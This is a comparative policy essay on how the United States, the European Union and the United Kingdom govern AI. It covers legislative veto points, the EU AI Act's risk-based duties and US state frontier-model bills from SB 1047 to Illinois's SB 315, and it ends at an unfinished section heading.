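# How the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom Govern AI: Institutions, Speed and Content

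## How laws are made in Washington, Brussels and London

AI governance is the laws, agencies, tests and court rulings that a society uses to control how companies build and use artificial intelligence. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom face the same technology and largely the same few companies, but govern them differently. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, a single general law for all 27 member states. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, and presidents, state legislatures and judges have set much of US AI policy instead. The UK leaves AI mostly to its existing regulators and still has no general AI bill.

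Ideology explains some of this, and so does the fact that most leading AI companies are American. Political rules that long predate AI may also explain part of it. They determine how voters choose lawmakers, how many separate bodies must agree before a bill becomes law, and who can act when those bodies disagree.

### The United States

Americans elect the president, the House of Representatives and the Senate separately. The House has 435 members, one per district, all of whom face election every two years. Nearly every state fills its House seats by first past the post, in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins. The Senate has 100 members, two per state regardless of population, who serve six-year terms. About a third of Senate seats come up for election every two years. Presidents serve four-year terms and win office state by state. Because these elections follow different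 calendars and maps, voters often give one party the presidency and the other a chamber of Congress. A president who loses Congress stays in office but finds it much harder to pass laws.

Both chambers of Congress must pass a bill in the same wording, and then the president must sign it. If the president vetoes it, Congress can still enact it with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, but it rarely gets that many.

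A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but ending debate on it takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can block a final vote. This requirement comes from the Senate's own rules, not the Constitution. After the 2024 elections the Republicans held the presidency, the House and 53 Senate seats, but they still needed seven senators from outside the party to end debate on an ordinary bill. Budget bills can avoid the 60-vote rule through a procedure called reconciliation, but only for provisions that mainly affect spending or revenue. Safety duties for AI developers would not easily qualify. Members therefore often try to attach a stalled measure to a bill that Congress is reluctant to let fail, such as the annual defence authorisation.

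A president can act without a vote in Congress by issuing an executive order, which is a written instruction to federal agencies. An order can do less than a statute, because it must rest on a power that the Constitution or an existing law already gives the president, and it cannot spend money that Congress has not approved. Courts can strike it down, and the next president can cancel it without Congress.

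The fifty states can also regulate AI. The Constitution lists the powers of Congress and leaves the rest to the states, so a state legislature needs no permission from Washington to regulate companies that do business in the state. In many states one party controls both the governorship and the legislature, which removes the usual cause of deadlock. The main limit is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state AI laws only by passing a law, which is subject to the same 60-vote rule in the Senate. The rule therefore makes it harder for Congress to impose new duties on AI companies and to override state laws that those companies oppose.

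### The European Union

With few exceptions, only the European Commission can propose an EU law. The Commission is the EU's executive, with one member from each of the 27 countries. The European Parliament and the national governments can ask it for a proposal but cannot introduce one, and the Commission can withdraw a proposal during negotiations. It is an unusual executive by British standards. *The Consensus Model of Democracy* (Lijphart, 2012) describes it as a permanent coalition of nations that in practice also unites left, centre and right. The European Parliament approves each new Commission after a European election and can dismiss it only by a two-thirds vote.

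Voters elect the Parliament every five years. Each country runs its own election, but all use some form of proportional representation, in which parties win seats roughly in line with their share of the vote. As a result, no group has a majority. When the current Parliament first met in July 2024, the centre-right European People's Party had 188 of the 720 seats and the Socialists had 136, which left them 37 short of a majority together. Adding the 77 liberals would give them one, but the centre-right could also reach a majority with the groups to its right. No coalition agreement binds any of these groups, so different laws may pass with different majorities. Lijphart notes that the groups are also considerably less cohesive than parties in national parliaments.

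The other half of the legislature is the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 governments vote. It usually decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the population. That means at least 15 countries, with about 293 million of the EU's roughly 450 million people.

Suppose that Germany, France and Italy oppose a strict rule on AI and the other 24 governments support it. The supporters are 89% of the states, which is more than enough, but they have only about 53% of the population, short of the required 65%. The rule still passes, because the EU treaties also require a blocking group to contain at least four states. If Malta, with 0.1% of the population, joins the opponents, the rule fails. Even the largest states therefore need allies, and a government that expects to lose usually does better to bargain over the text than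 to vote no.

Parliament and the Council must approve identical wording, which they mostly agree on in a trilogue, a negotiation with the Commission. Each first settles its own position. Parliament then sends the member in charge of the bill and counterparts from the other political groups, while the country holding the Council's rotating six-month presidency speaks for the governments. The negotiators meet in private and work from a document that sets the three institutions' versions side by side, leaving the most contested articles to the end. Parliament and the Council then vote on the deal. They seldom reject it, because all the larger groups and most governments have something in it that they want to keep.

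An EU law can be a directive, which sets goals that each member country must then write into its own law, or a regulation, which applies directly in every member country. The AI Act is a regulation.

### The United Kingdom

British voters elect the 650 members of the House of Commons by first past the post, and the party that wins most of the seats supplies the prime minister and the cabinet. One election therefore decides both who makes the law and who runs the government.

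The system can turn a modest share of the vote into a very large majority. In July 2024 Labour won 33.7% of the vote and 411 seats, roughly 63% of the House of Commons, according to *How many votes did Labour get in 2024?* (2025) by the Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for proportional representation. It was the smallest vote share for any majority government since the Second World War, according to Miori and Green's *The Most Disproportionate UK Election*. Labour's seats doubled from 202 in 2019, although its vote share rose only 1.6 points, from 32.1%. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, won five seats with 14.3% of the vote, while the Liberal Democrats won 72 with 12.2%.

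The distribution of votes explains Labour's majority. Miori and Green count any vote for a losing candidate as wasted. By that measure, half of Labour's votes were wasted in 2019, but only 22% in 2024. Supporters of Labour and the Liberal Democrats voted tactically for whichever party could beat the local Conservative, while Reform UK split the vote on the right and lowered the number of votes Labour needed to win a seat. None of this depended on Labour becoming much more popular, and Miori and Green doubt that it will last until the next election. Until then, Labour can use its majority to pass laws as it could any other.

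A British government also controls the parliamentary calendar. Russell and Gover's *Taking Back Control* describes the Commons agenda as unusually executive-dominated by international standards, mainly because of Standing Order No. 14, whose current form dates from 1902. It gives government business precedence at every sitting, with listed exceptions. The text published by UK Parliament reserves 35 days in each session for topics that backbenchers choose, at least 27 of them in the main chamber. An MP outside the government can introduce a bill on AI, but it will usually run out of time without government help.

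This control weakens when a government lacks a majority, as happened in 2019. Theresa May's government had no majority of its own and was losing votes on Brexit, and on 25 March MPs voted to take control of the agenda. Policy Exchange's *Endangering Constitutional Government* (2019) criticised this as an attempt by MPs to take on the role of government. A week later, as Parallel Parliament's *Business of the House Debate* (2019) records, the Conservative MP Bernard Jenkin compared Standing Order No. 14 to the American president's veto, since each lets the executive stop bills it dislikes. The comparison holds only in part, because overriding a president takes two-thirds of both chambers, whereas a bare majority of MPs can set a standing order aside. A government with 411 seats is unlikely to lose such a vote.

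The remaining checks are weak. The unelected House of Lords can amend bills and delay most of them by about a year, but the Commons can then pass them without the Lords' consent. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

### Counting vetoes

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, proposed comparing political systems by their veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement is needed to change the law. Some veto players are institutions, such as a president or a legislative chamber, and others are parties, such as the members of a governing coalition. Political scientists had long compared systems by one feature at a time, such as whether they were presidential or parliamentary, had one chamber or two, or had two parties or many. Tsebelis objected that this doesn't help with combinations of features. For example, it doesn't show whether change should be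 easier in a presidential system with one chamber and many parties or in a parliamentary system with two chambers and two parties.

A small example shows why the answer matters. Suppose the strictness of AI law is measured from 0 to 10, current law is at 2, and each veto player has a favourite point and accepts any change that moves the law closer to it. A governing party that favours 6 will accept anything between 2 and 10, and if it is the only veto player, it can set the law at 6. If a second chamber whose majority favours 3 must also agree, the range acceptable to both shrinks to between 2 and 4. If a president who favours 1 also has a veto, no change is acceptable to all three, so the law stays at 2 even though two of them want it stricter. A president who favours 5 would not narrow the range, because he or she would accept everything between 2 and 4.

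The difficulty of passing a law depends on the number of vetoes and on how far apart the views of the people who hold them are. Tsebelis adds that it also depends on the cohesion of each player. A chamber whose members all think alike is harder to move than one with varied opinions, where a sponsor who loses some votes can look for others. By this reasoning, the loose discipline of the European Parliament should make laws easier to pass.

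If veto players are the actors who can block a law, Britain has one when a single party holds a majority. An ordinary American bill has three, the House, the Senate and the president, and the Senate's 60-vote rule in effect adds the Senate minority as a fourth. An EU law needs the approval of both Parliament and the Council, and the Commission can prevent a law by never proposing it.

A law that needs many approvals to pass also needs many to repeal. Policy is therefore more stable when there are more veto players or when their preferences are further apart, as Tsebelis later argued in the book *Veto Players*.

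### Majorities and consensus

Veto counts measure how hard it is to change the law, but not whether easy change is good. Lijphart's work bears more directly on that. In the introduction to *Patterns of Democracy*, Lijphart (2012) gives two answers to the question of who should govern when people disagree. Majoritarian democracy gives power to the majority, or even just the largest group, while consensus democracy gives it to as many people as possible, through rules that spread power and push parties to bargain. He lists ten institutional differences between the two models and finds that they fall into two clusters. The first concerns parties and executives, and includes one-party cabinets versus coalitions and disproportional versus proportional elections. The second concerns the division of power between separate institutions through federalism, two strong chambers, a rigid constitution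 and courts that review laws.

Britain is Lijphart's main example of majoritarian democracy, and the EU comes close to his consensus model on both clusters of traits. The United States is mixed, because it has two parties and winner-takes-all elections, as Britain does, but divides power among institutions about as thoroughly as any democracy. It therefore has many vetoes but few of the coalition habits that help Europeans reach agreement despite their own vetoes.

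Lijphart (2012) argues in *Effective Government and Policy-Making* that majoritarian government, usually defended for getting things done, may make decisions faster but does not make better ones. The chapter's example is the poll tax, a local tax that a British government pushed through in the 1980s. Almost everyone now regards it as a disaster, and a slower debate would probably have stopped it. Lijphart also argues that a new majority may undo what the last one did, and that policies with broad support are more likely to survive implementation.

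Lijphart tested the general claim on 36 democracies, allowing for their wealth, education and population. The typical consensus democracy scored about 0.25 higher than the typical majoritarian one on expert ratings of government effectiveness, which run from −2.5 to +2.5. The effect on regulatory quality, the rating most relevant here, was about half as large and not statistically significant. The sample did not include the EU, and none of the measures covered how long a law took to pass. The results are therefore decent evidence that sharing power does not make governments worse at governing, but not much evidence that the EU regulates well.

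### Styles of regulation

Two countries can pass similar laws and then apply them differently. David Vogel's *National Styles of Regulation* (1986) compared environmental policy in Britain and the United States, and Kagan's *What Makes Uncle Sammy Sue?* (1988) reviewed the findings at length. American statutes were long and detailed, with fixed deadlines and fines of up to $25,000 a day. Regulators had to publish their drafts and defend their evidence, often in court. British statutes were short and broadly worded. Inspectors settled the limits for each plant in private talks with the company and almost never prosecuted.

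Vogel found no clear evidence that either approach cleaned up more pollution than the other. British executives could not recall a single demand from inspectors that they thought unreasonable. Vogel took this to mean that the inspectors were sensible, though it could also mean that they asked for too little.

Vogel attributed the contrast mainly to culture. British businessmen deferred to a respected civil service, while American executives looked down on theirs, and the American public trusted neither group. Robert Kagan, also at Berkeley, found this explanation unsatisfactory because the same combative style appeared in American schools, prisons and police stations, where big business was not involved. He put more weight on political structure. Where power is fragmented and parties cannot discipline their members, a sponsor has to build a new coalition for every bill, and the resulting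 statutes look like "detailed treaties negotiated by mutually suspicious nations". Winners who distrust the agencies write a right to sue into the statute, and losers go to court, where independent and often political judges may give them what the legislature refused.

Kagan calls this adversarial legalism. In a January 2026 interview, The Regulatory Review's *Regulation in a Litigious State*, Kagan defines it as making and applying policy through legal contests that the parties and their lawyers dominate. Continental Europe leans towards what Kagan calls bureaucratic legalism, which also has many formal rules but leaves judges and officials in charge. *Regulation, Litigation, and Reform* (Farhang, 2014) counts more than 1.6 million lawsuits to enforce US federal laws in a decade, about 97% of them brought by private parties. Kagan thinks litigation should play as small a part in regulation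 as possible because it is slow and expensive, but also holds that the threat of a lawsuit keeps officials close to what the statute requires.

Kagan wrote in his 1988 review that membership of the European Community was already putting pressure on Britain's informal style, because a common market needs uniform rules to assure each country that the others are not going easy on their own firms. That would explain why the EU writes long, uniform laws, and why Britain has had more room for its informal style since it left. Some scholars expect the EU to become more litigious as well. Daniel Kelemen, in The Regulatory Review's *Kagan the Comparativist* (2013), argues that a milder "Eurolegalism" is spreading there, while Kagan has maintained that national legal traditions will hold it back.

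Both the style and the strictness of regulation can change. Vogel (2013) recounts in *How the United States Became a Regulatory Laggard* that until about 1990 American rules on health, safety and the environment were usually the toughest anywhere. The United States was the first country to impose strict controls on car emissions and the first to ban leaded petrol outright. The EU then overtook it, with tighter rules on genetically modified food, chemicals and greenhouse gases. Vogel argues that this happened because European voters demanded more protection while American voters demanded less, the Republican Party turned against regulation, and the EU adopted the precautionary principle, which lets officials restrict a technology before anyone has proved the harm. The American constitution stayed the same throughout, so while institutions may explain why Congress finds it hard to act, they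 did not stop it from leading the world for thirty years, when the two parties wanted similar things.

### What the theories predict for AI

Britain's political system should allow it to legislate the fastest of the three. Only one actor's agreement is needed to change the law, and the government holds a majority of seats in the Commons and has priority in Parliament's timetable. No court can strike down an Act of Parliament. Given Britain's regulatory tradition, an AI law would probably be short and leave the details to regulators. A new government could reverse it as quickly as it was passed.

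The EU is likely to legislate slowly. The Commission has to draft the law, Parliament has to build a new majority for it, and at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, have to support it. They all then have to agree on the same text. The resulting laws are likely to be broad and detailed, because so many participants had to get something from them and because a single market needs uniform rules. They are also likely to last, since anyone who wants to repeal them must gather a similar coalition.

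AI legislation in the United States is likely to stall in Congress. People who want rules will then probably turn to institutions with fewer vetoes: presidents, who can sign orders; states, where one party often controls both the legislature and the governorship; and courts, where a single plaintiff can start a case. We should therefore see early action in many places, with gaps and contradictions between them, and a long fight over federal preemption of state laws that Congress has trouble ending either way.

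Britain has no AI bill, which is an obvious difficulty for the British prediction. The theory can be defended on the grounds that a count of veto players measures what a government can do, not what it wants to do. If the only veto player does not want a bill, there will be no bill, and MPs who disagree will struggle even to get a debate on one. That defence is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any failure to legislate can be blamed on lack of will. It therefore helps to state in advance what would count against each prediction. It would count against the British prediction if a government clearly wanted an AI law, kept its majority and still could not pass one. An early reversal, with the same institutions reopening their own law before it had taken full effect, would count against the EU prediction, and a major federal AI statute passed while the parties were still far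 apart would count against the US one.

Three cases cannot settle much. Tsebelis warned that Britain and the United States differ in so many ways, from party discipline to the power of their courts, that almost any of these differences could explain a given outcome. Adding the EU helps only a little. The later sections still make the best case for each system and then test the predictions.

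## The case for the EU's single binding law

The AI Act is as broad and detailed as the theories suggest an EU law would be, and its defenders see both features as strengths. Without an EU-wide law, a company that sells software across the EU could face different AI rules in each of the 27 member countries. The Act's preamble, in the Council of the EU text, gives this as a reason to legislate at EU level, since diverging national rules could break up the single market and leave companies unsure what the law requires.

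Defenders also argue that older laws give people too little protection. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a person who loses a job or a public benefit may not be able to tell whether they were treated unfairly. Discrimination law already covers such cases, but it usually depends on the victim noticing and complaining. Under the AI Act, the company that makes the system has duties to meet before anyone uses it.

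Two critics of the Act, Lee-Makiyama and Lozano, clearly explain why the EU wanted a binding law and not just guidance. Their paper for the free-trade think tank ECIPE, *Empires of Exceptionalism*, points out that citizens' rights in the EU are largely a national matter. The EU's Court of Justice can test a national measure against the Charter of Fundamental Rights only if the measure is linked to EU law. A binding AI law supplies that link, so a government that started scoring its citizens' social behaviour would be breaking EU law, not just ignoring advice. This matters because many member states were dictatorships within living memory.

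Lee-Makiyama and Lozano also suspect a more self-interested motive. They argue that France and Germany did not want Ireland, Sweden or Estonia to attract investment with lighter rules. A defender of the single law can accept this, since Kagan gave much the same reason why a common market needs uniform rules.

The last argument is that the Act is legitimate because it had broad support. All 27 governments endorsed it, and most centre-right, Socialist and liberal members of the European Parliament voted for it, so no single party or country imposed it on the rest. Lijphart holds that broadly supported policies survive implementation better, which gives the argument some weight. But a deal between negotiators is only indirect evidence of public consent, and probably few people vote in European elections with AI in mind.

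### What the Act requires

The Act mostly regulates uses of AI, and it imposes stricter duties on more dangerous uses. It bans nine practices. The European Commission's list includes social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the mass scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The Omnibus added the ninth ban, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

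High-risk systems are legal but are subject to the most duties. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as software in a surgical robot. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and policing. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to lighter transparency duties, which require that people know they are talking to a machine or looking at an artificial image. A spam filter is subject to almost no new duties.

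Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose AI models to the Commission's 2021 proposal (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, tell firms that build on them what the models can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model has systemic risk if it is capable enough to cause harm across the whole EU market, and the 2024 text presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

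A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Nearly 1,000 people helped draft it, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. The code is detailed about how a company runs itself. One commitment asks developers to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money and computing power. This commitment has itself needed further guidance, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a legal analysis of it with a checklist.

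The maximum fine depends on the breach. *Art. 99 AI Act*, a guide by the consultancy DATUREX, lists €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for breaches of the high-risk rules, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones. For a banned practice, a company with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €70 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €140,000.

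### One product, from classification to sale

Suppose a company in Lyon sells software that compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters a list of the five best candidates. Under the AI Act's definitions, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the company is the provider and an employer that uses the tool is a deployer. A Texas firm that sold the same tool in France would have the same duties as the Lyon company.

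The company first has to classify the tool by its intended purpose, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that these systems are included because they affect careers and livelihoods and may repeat old patterns of discrimination against women, older workers, disabled people and minorities. The Commission's *Employment* page lists an almost identical ranking tool as an example of a high-risk system. Recruiters can overrule the ranking, but the tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decision.

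Article 6 exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for an assessment. This covers software that schedules interviews or checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register. The company's ranking tool does not qualify, because it influences who gets the job. It also profiles applicants, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them, and an Annex III system that does so is always high-risk.

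The company must therefore look for risks throughout the tool's life, examine its training data for bias, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and tell employers how accurate the tool is. Recruiters must be able to understand its results and overrule them. If tests showed that it gave lower scores to women who had taken time off to raise children, the company would have to deal with the problem before selling the tool.

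The provider then carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. For hiring tools, the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* prescribes a procedure "based on internal control", with no outside assessor. The company checks its own documentation and quality system, signs a declaration, applies the CE mark also used on toys and kettles, and registers the tool in an EU database. Following official European technical standards would give it a legal presumption of compliance, but only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared when European Parliament Research updated its account in October 2026. The high-risk duties for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027.

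Once the tool is on sale, employers who use it must tell applicants so and assign competent people to oversee it. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision. The provider must keep monitoring the tool and report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Article 2 of the Act lets member states keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, so the rules in this area can differ across the 27 countries. The Lyon company's customers in one country may therefore have duties that its customers in a neighbouring country do not.

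### Why it resembles a product-safety law

The AI Act follows a standard product-safety template, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) observes, although people usually describe the Act as a law about rights. Product-safety laws, such as those covering lifts, define the product and the companies responsible for it, set general requirements, leave the detail to technical standards, and require the manufacturer to show that the product conforms before selling it.

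The EU's limited powers help explain the choice. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, but Article 114 of its treaty, the Act's main legal basis, lets it harmonise national rules for the single market. Rules for putting a product on sale are an obvious use of that power. The template was also familiar to regulators and manufacturers, and AI inside a medical device could go through the same checks as the rest of the device.

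It suits the ranking tool fairly well, because the tool has a known purpose and its provider can work out what might go wrong. The fit is not perfect, because although engineers can test whether a cable holds a given weight, they have no agreed figure for how large a difference between men's and women's scores makes a ranking unfair.

General-purpose models do not fit product regulation well. The same model may rank applicants, write software and advise patients, so it has no single intended purpose to test against. The GW Regulatory Studies Center adds that such a model is more of a service than a product. The Act therefore classifies these models by capability instead of use, and the Code of Practice regulates the developer's organisation at least as much as the model. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested the usual product standards for general-purpose models, and following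 the code does not give a developer the presumption of compliance that following such standards would, according to European Parliament Research.

Awkward cases arise where the two parts of the Act meet. If the Lyon company builds its tool on an American model, it is responsible for the whole tool but cannot inspect the model's training data, and has to rely on what the developer tells it. An employer that skips the specialist tool and asks a general chatbot to rank the CVs could become the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act can treat whoever gives a system a high-risk purpose as its provider. The employer would then have to carry out a conformity assessment, which few personnel departments are ready to do.

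### The Brussels effect

Defenders hope that the Act will raise standards outside Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect and explained the theory in a 2020 book of that name. Foreign companies must follow EU rules when they sell in the EU. They may choose to follow them everywhere if the EU market is too valuable to leave, its rules are the strictest, and separate versions for other markets would cost more than a single one. Bradford says the effect also requires that the EU can enforce its rules and that companies cannot escape them by moving elsewhere. Foreign governments may later copy the rules, partly because companies that already comply want their rivals to do the same.

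The standard example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which many global companies chose to apply worldwide. Whether they do the same with the EU's AI rules depends largely on how easily they can sell different versions of a product in different markets. A developer that tests and documents a large model for the EU has done the work for all its customers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code of Practice in 2025, while Meta refused. All three signatories had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, which weakens the signatures as evidence of the EU's influence. The ranking tool would be easier to split, since its provider could offer logs and detailed documentation to European employers and sell a plainer version elsewhere.

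Companies can also respond to strict rules by withholding a product from Europe instead of changing it for everyone. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano cite two cases from 2024, when Meta withheld an advanced model from the EU and Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features. Neither case is strong evidence about the AI Act itself, because Meta blamed unpredictable regulators and the GDPR, and Apple blamed an EU competition law.

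The evidence that other governments are copying the Act is also mixed. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano think it inspired SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that newer laws in California, New York and Illinois are making American regulation more like the AI Act. But those laws apply to frontier developers and have no equivalent of Annex III, and similar laws can have separate origins. A Brussels effect is plausible for the testing and documentation of large models. It is too early to tell for the high-risk rules, since companies do not yet have to follow them even in Europe.

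### The cost to small firms

*Navigating the AI regulatory landscape* (Perboli, Simionato and Pratali, 2025) warns that compliance could cost small firms disproportionately. The Commission estimates the extra cost for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). The higher figure is about 10% of annual revenue for a provider with sales of €400,000, and about 0.1% for one with €40 million. Such estimates are hard to trust while most of the technical standards remain unfinished. The standards may also favour big companies. The University of Turku reports criticism that the drafting process is opaque and that well-resourced technology companies could capture it.

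EU lawmakers have partly accepted the complaint. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they acknowledge a compliance burden "heavier than expected", but attribute it to delays in standards and in member states' preparations, not to the duties themselves.

Defenders reply that most software is not high-risk, and that small firms get lower maximum fines, simpler paperwork and supervised test schemes. The Omnibus extends some of this help to somewhat larger firms. Defenders also think that critics should compare the AI Act with a patchwork of national laws, under which a start-up with customers in five countries might have to comply five times instead of once. This is a good argument for firms that export, but not for a firm that sells only at home, which bears the cost of a common rule and gets little from the common market. The argument also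 assumes that many countries would have passed their own AI laws, and nobody can know whether they would have.

### Self-assessment and exemptions

Other critics think the Act requires too little. The Lyon company decides for itself whether its tool is high-risk and then whether it complies, and the tool may screen thousands of applicants before any outsider examines it. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission lists exceptions to the Act's ban on live facial recognition by police: searching for victims of certain crimes, preventing terrorist attacks and other threats to life, and finding suspects in serious cases. The GW Regulatory Studies Center considers a draft bill in the US Congress more demanding, because it would require an independent assessment where the EU accepts the manufacturer's own declaration.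 But the bill covers only frontier developers and would not apply to a hiring tool.

A company that exempts its own system from the Act's high-risk rules must document its reasons before the product goes on sale, register the system and give the documentation to the authorities if they ask. The European Commission also reads the exemptions narrowly. In one of its examples, a background-check system formally sends its results to a human reviewer but still counts as high-risk, because in practice its scores heavily influence which candidates advance. Outside checks would catch more errors, but they would add to the costs that small firms already complain about.

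Lee-Makiyama and Lozano have the opposite worry, that the Act labels whole fields high-risk even where a system does little harm. Complaints from both sides do not prove that the Act has the balance right. Self-declaration works for kettles partly because an owner who gets a shock from a faulty one complains. A job applicant can learn that an employer used a ranking tool and can ask for an explanation, but cannot compare the result with those of hundreds of other applicants. Bias in the rankings shows up only in the provider's and employers' records, so protection depends on authorities inspecting those records without waiting for a complaint.

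### Who answers for a bad law

Lee-Makiyama and Lozano also question the incentives of EU lawmakers. Several institutions, 27 governments and party groups that most voters could not name share responsibility for each law. If a law fails, the argument goes, nobody in particular has to answer for it, and the EU can enforce it selectively or revise it in technical committees. California's governor could not share the blame in this way when deciding whether to sign SB 1047. On this view, the broad agreement that defenders call legitimacy also makes leaders legislate too readily, because they don't expect to be blamed.

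The mechanism is plausible, and it is a real drawback of the power-sharing that Lijphart recommends. A voter who dislikes the AI Act would have to find out how a national minister and several members of the European Parliament voted, and could then remove only a few of the hundreds of people responsible. But Lee-Makiyama and Lozano do not measure accountability or compare it with that of other systems when they assert that it is almost nonexistent. The Omnibus only partly fits their account. Parliament and the Council changed the Act by public votes, not in a technical committee, and recorded the unexpected burden. But the preamble attributes the trouble to delays and does not address whether the lawmakers' own deadlines were realistic. Shared blame may also have helped the Act's supporters by making it easier for governments to accept rules that powerful companies opposed.

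## The case for American state laws and courts

In 2024 the EU adopted one AI law for 27 countries, and two years later it had to amend that law for all of them. Americans who defend their own system think this is the wrong way to regulate a technology that nobody understands well yet. They would let states try different rules and copy what works, and leave the courts to deal with harms that no legislature foresaw. A state can correct a bad law on its own, and the other 49 don't have to follow that law in the meantime.

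In 1932 Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". AI seems well suited to state experiments because experts disagree about which dangers are serious and a rule may be out of date within a couple of years.

The approach also doesn't depend on Congress, which still hadn't reached consensus on AI rules in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). State legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by the GW Regulatory Studies Center's count. Defenders therefore only have to show that state laws are better than no law, even if a good federal law would be better still.

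### From SB 1047 to SB 315

The best evidence that states learn from one another is a series of four bills about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The first, California's SB 1047 of 2024, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. (The AI Act presumes systemic risk at a tenth as many operations.) Before training such a model, the developer had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

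If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it targeted the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous in high-risk settings. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

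SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, follows much of that advice. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model it releases. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it. SB 53 drops SB 1047's audit, shutdown requirement and ban on unreasonably risky releases. It still selects companies by size, which Newsom had criticised, so he probably objected at least as much to what SB 1047 required of developers as to which developers it covered.

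New York went through a similar process in a few months. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 banned unreasonably risky releases and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. New York still went further than California by requiring developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and by creating an office to oversee developers.

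Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, keeps the faster deadline and brings back the audit. It requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a duty with "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Developers must also send the state's emergency agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, as Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains. These summaries matter because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before selling it.

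| Bill | Who has the main duties | Deadline for incident reports | Independent audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | 72 hours | Yearly from 2026 | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 15 days | None | $1 million |
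| RAISE Act, New York (in force from January 2027) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315, Illinois (in force from January 2027) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the move from California's SB 53 to Illinois's SB 315 as a shift from disclosure to verification. The public mostly has to trust a company's claim that it follows its own framework under SB 53, whereas an outside auditor will check this under SB 315. If the framework is weak, however, the audit may confirm only that the company follows it.

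The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined 0.01% of that for a first violation in Illinois, whereas the AI Act's maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules is 3% of revenue. The state laws probably rely more on embarrassment and whistleblowers than on fines.

### What the states have learned so far

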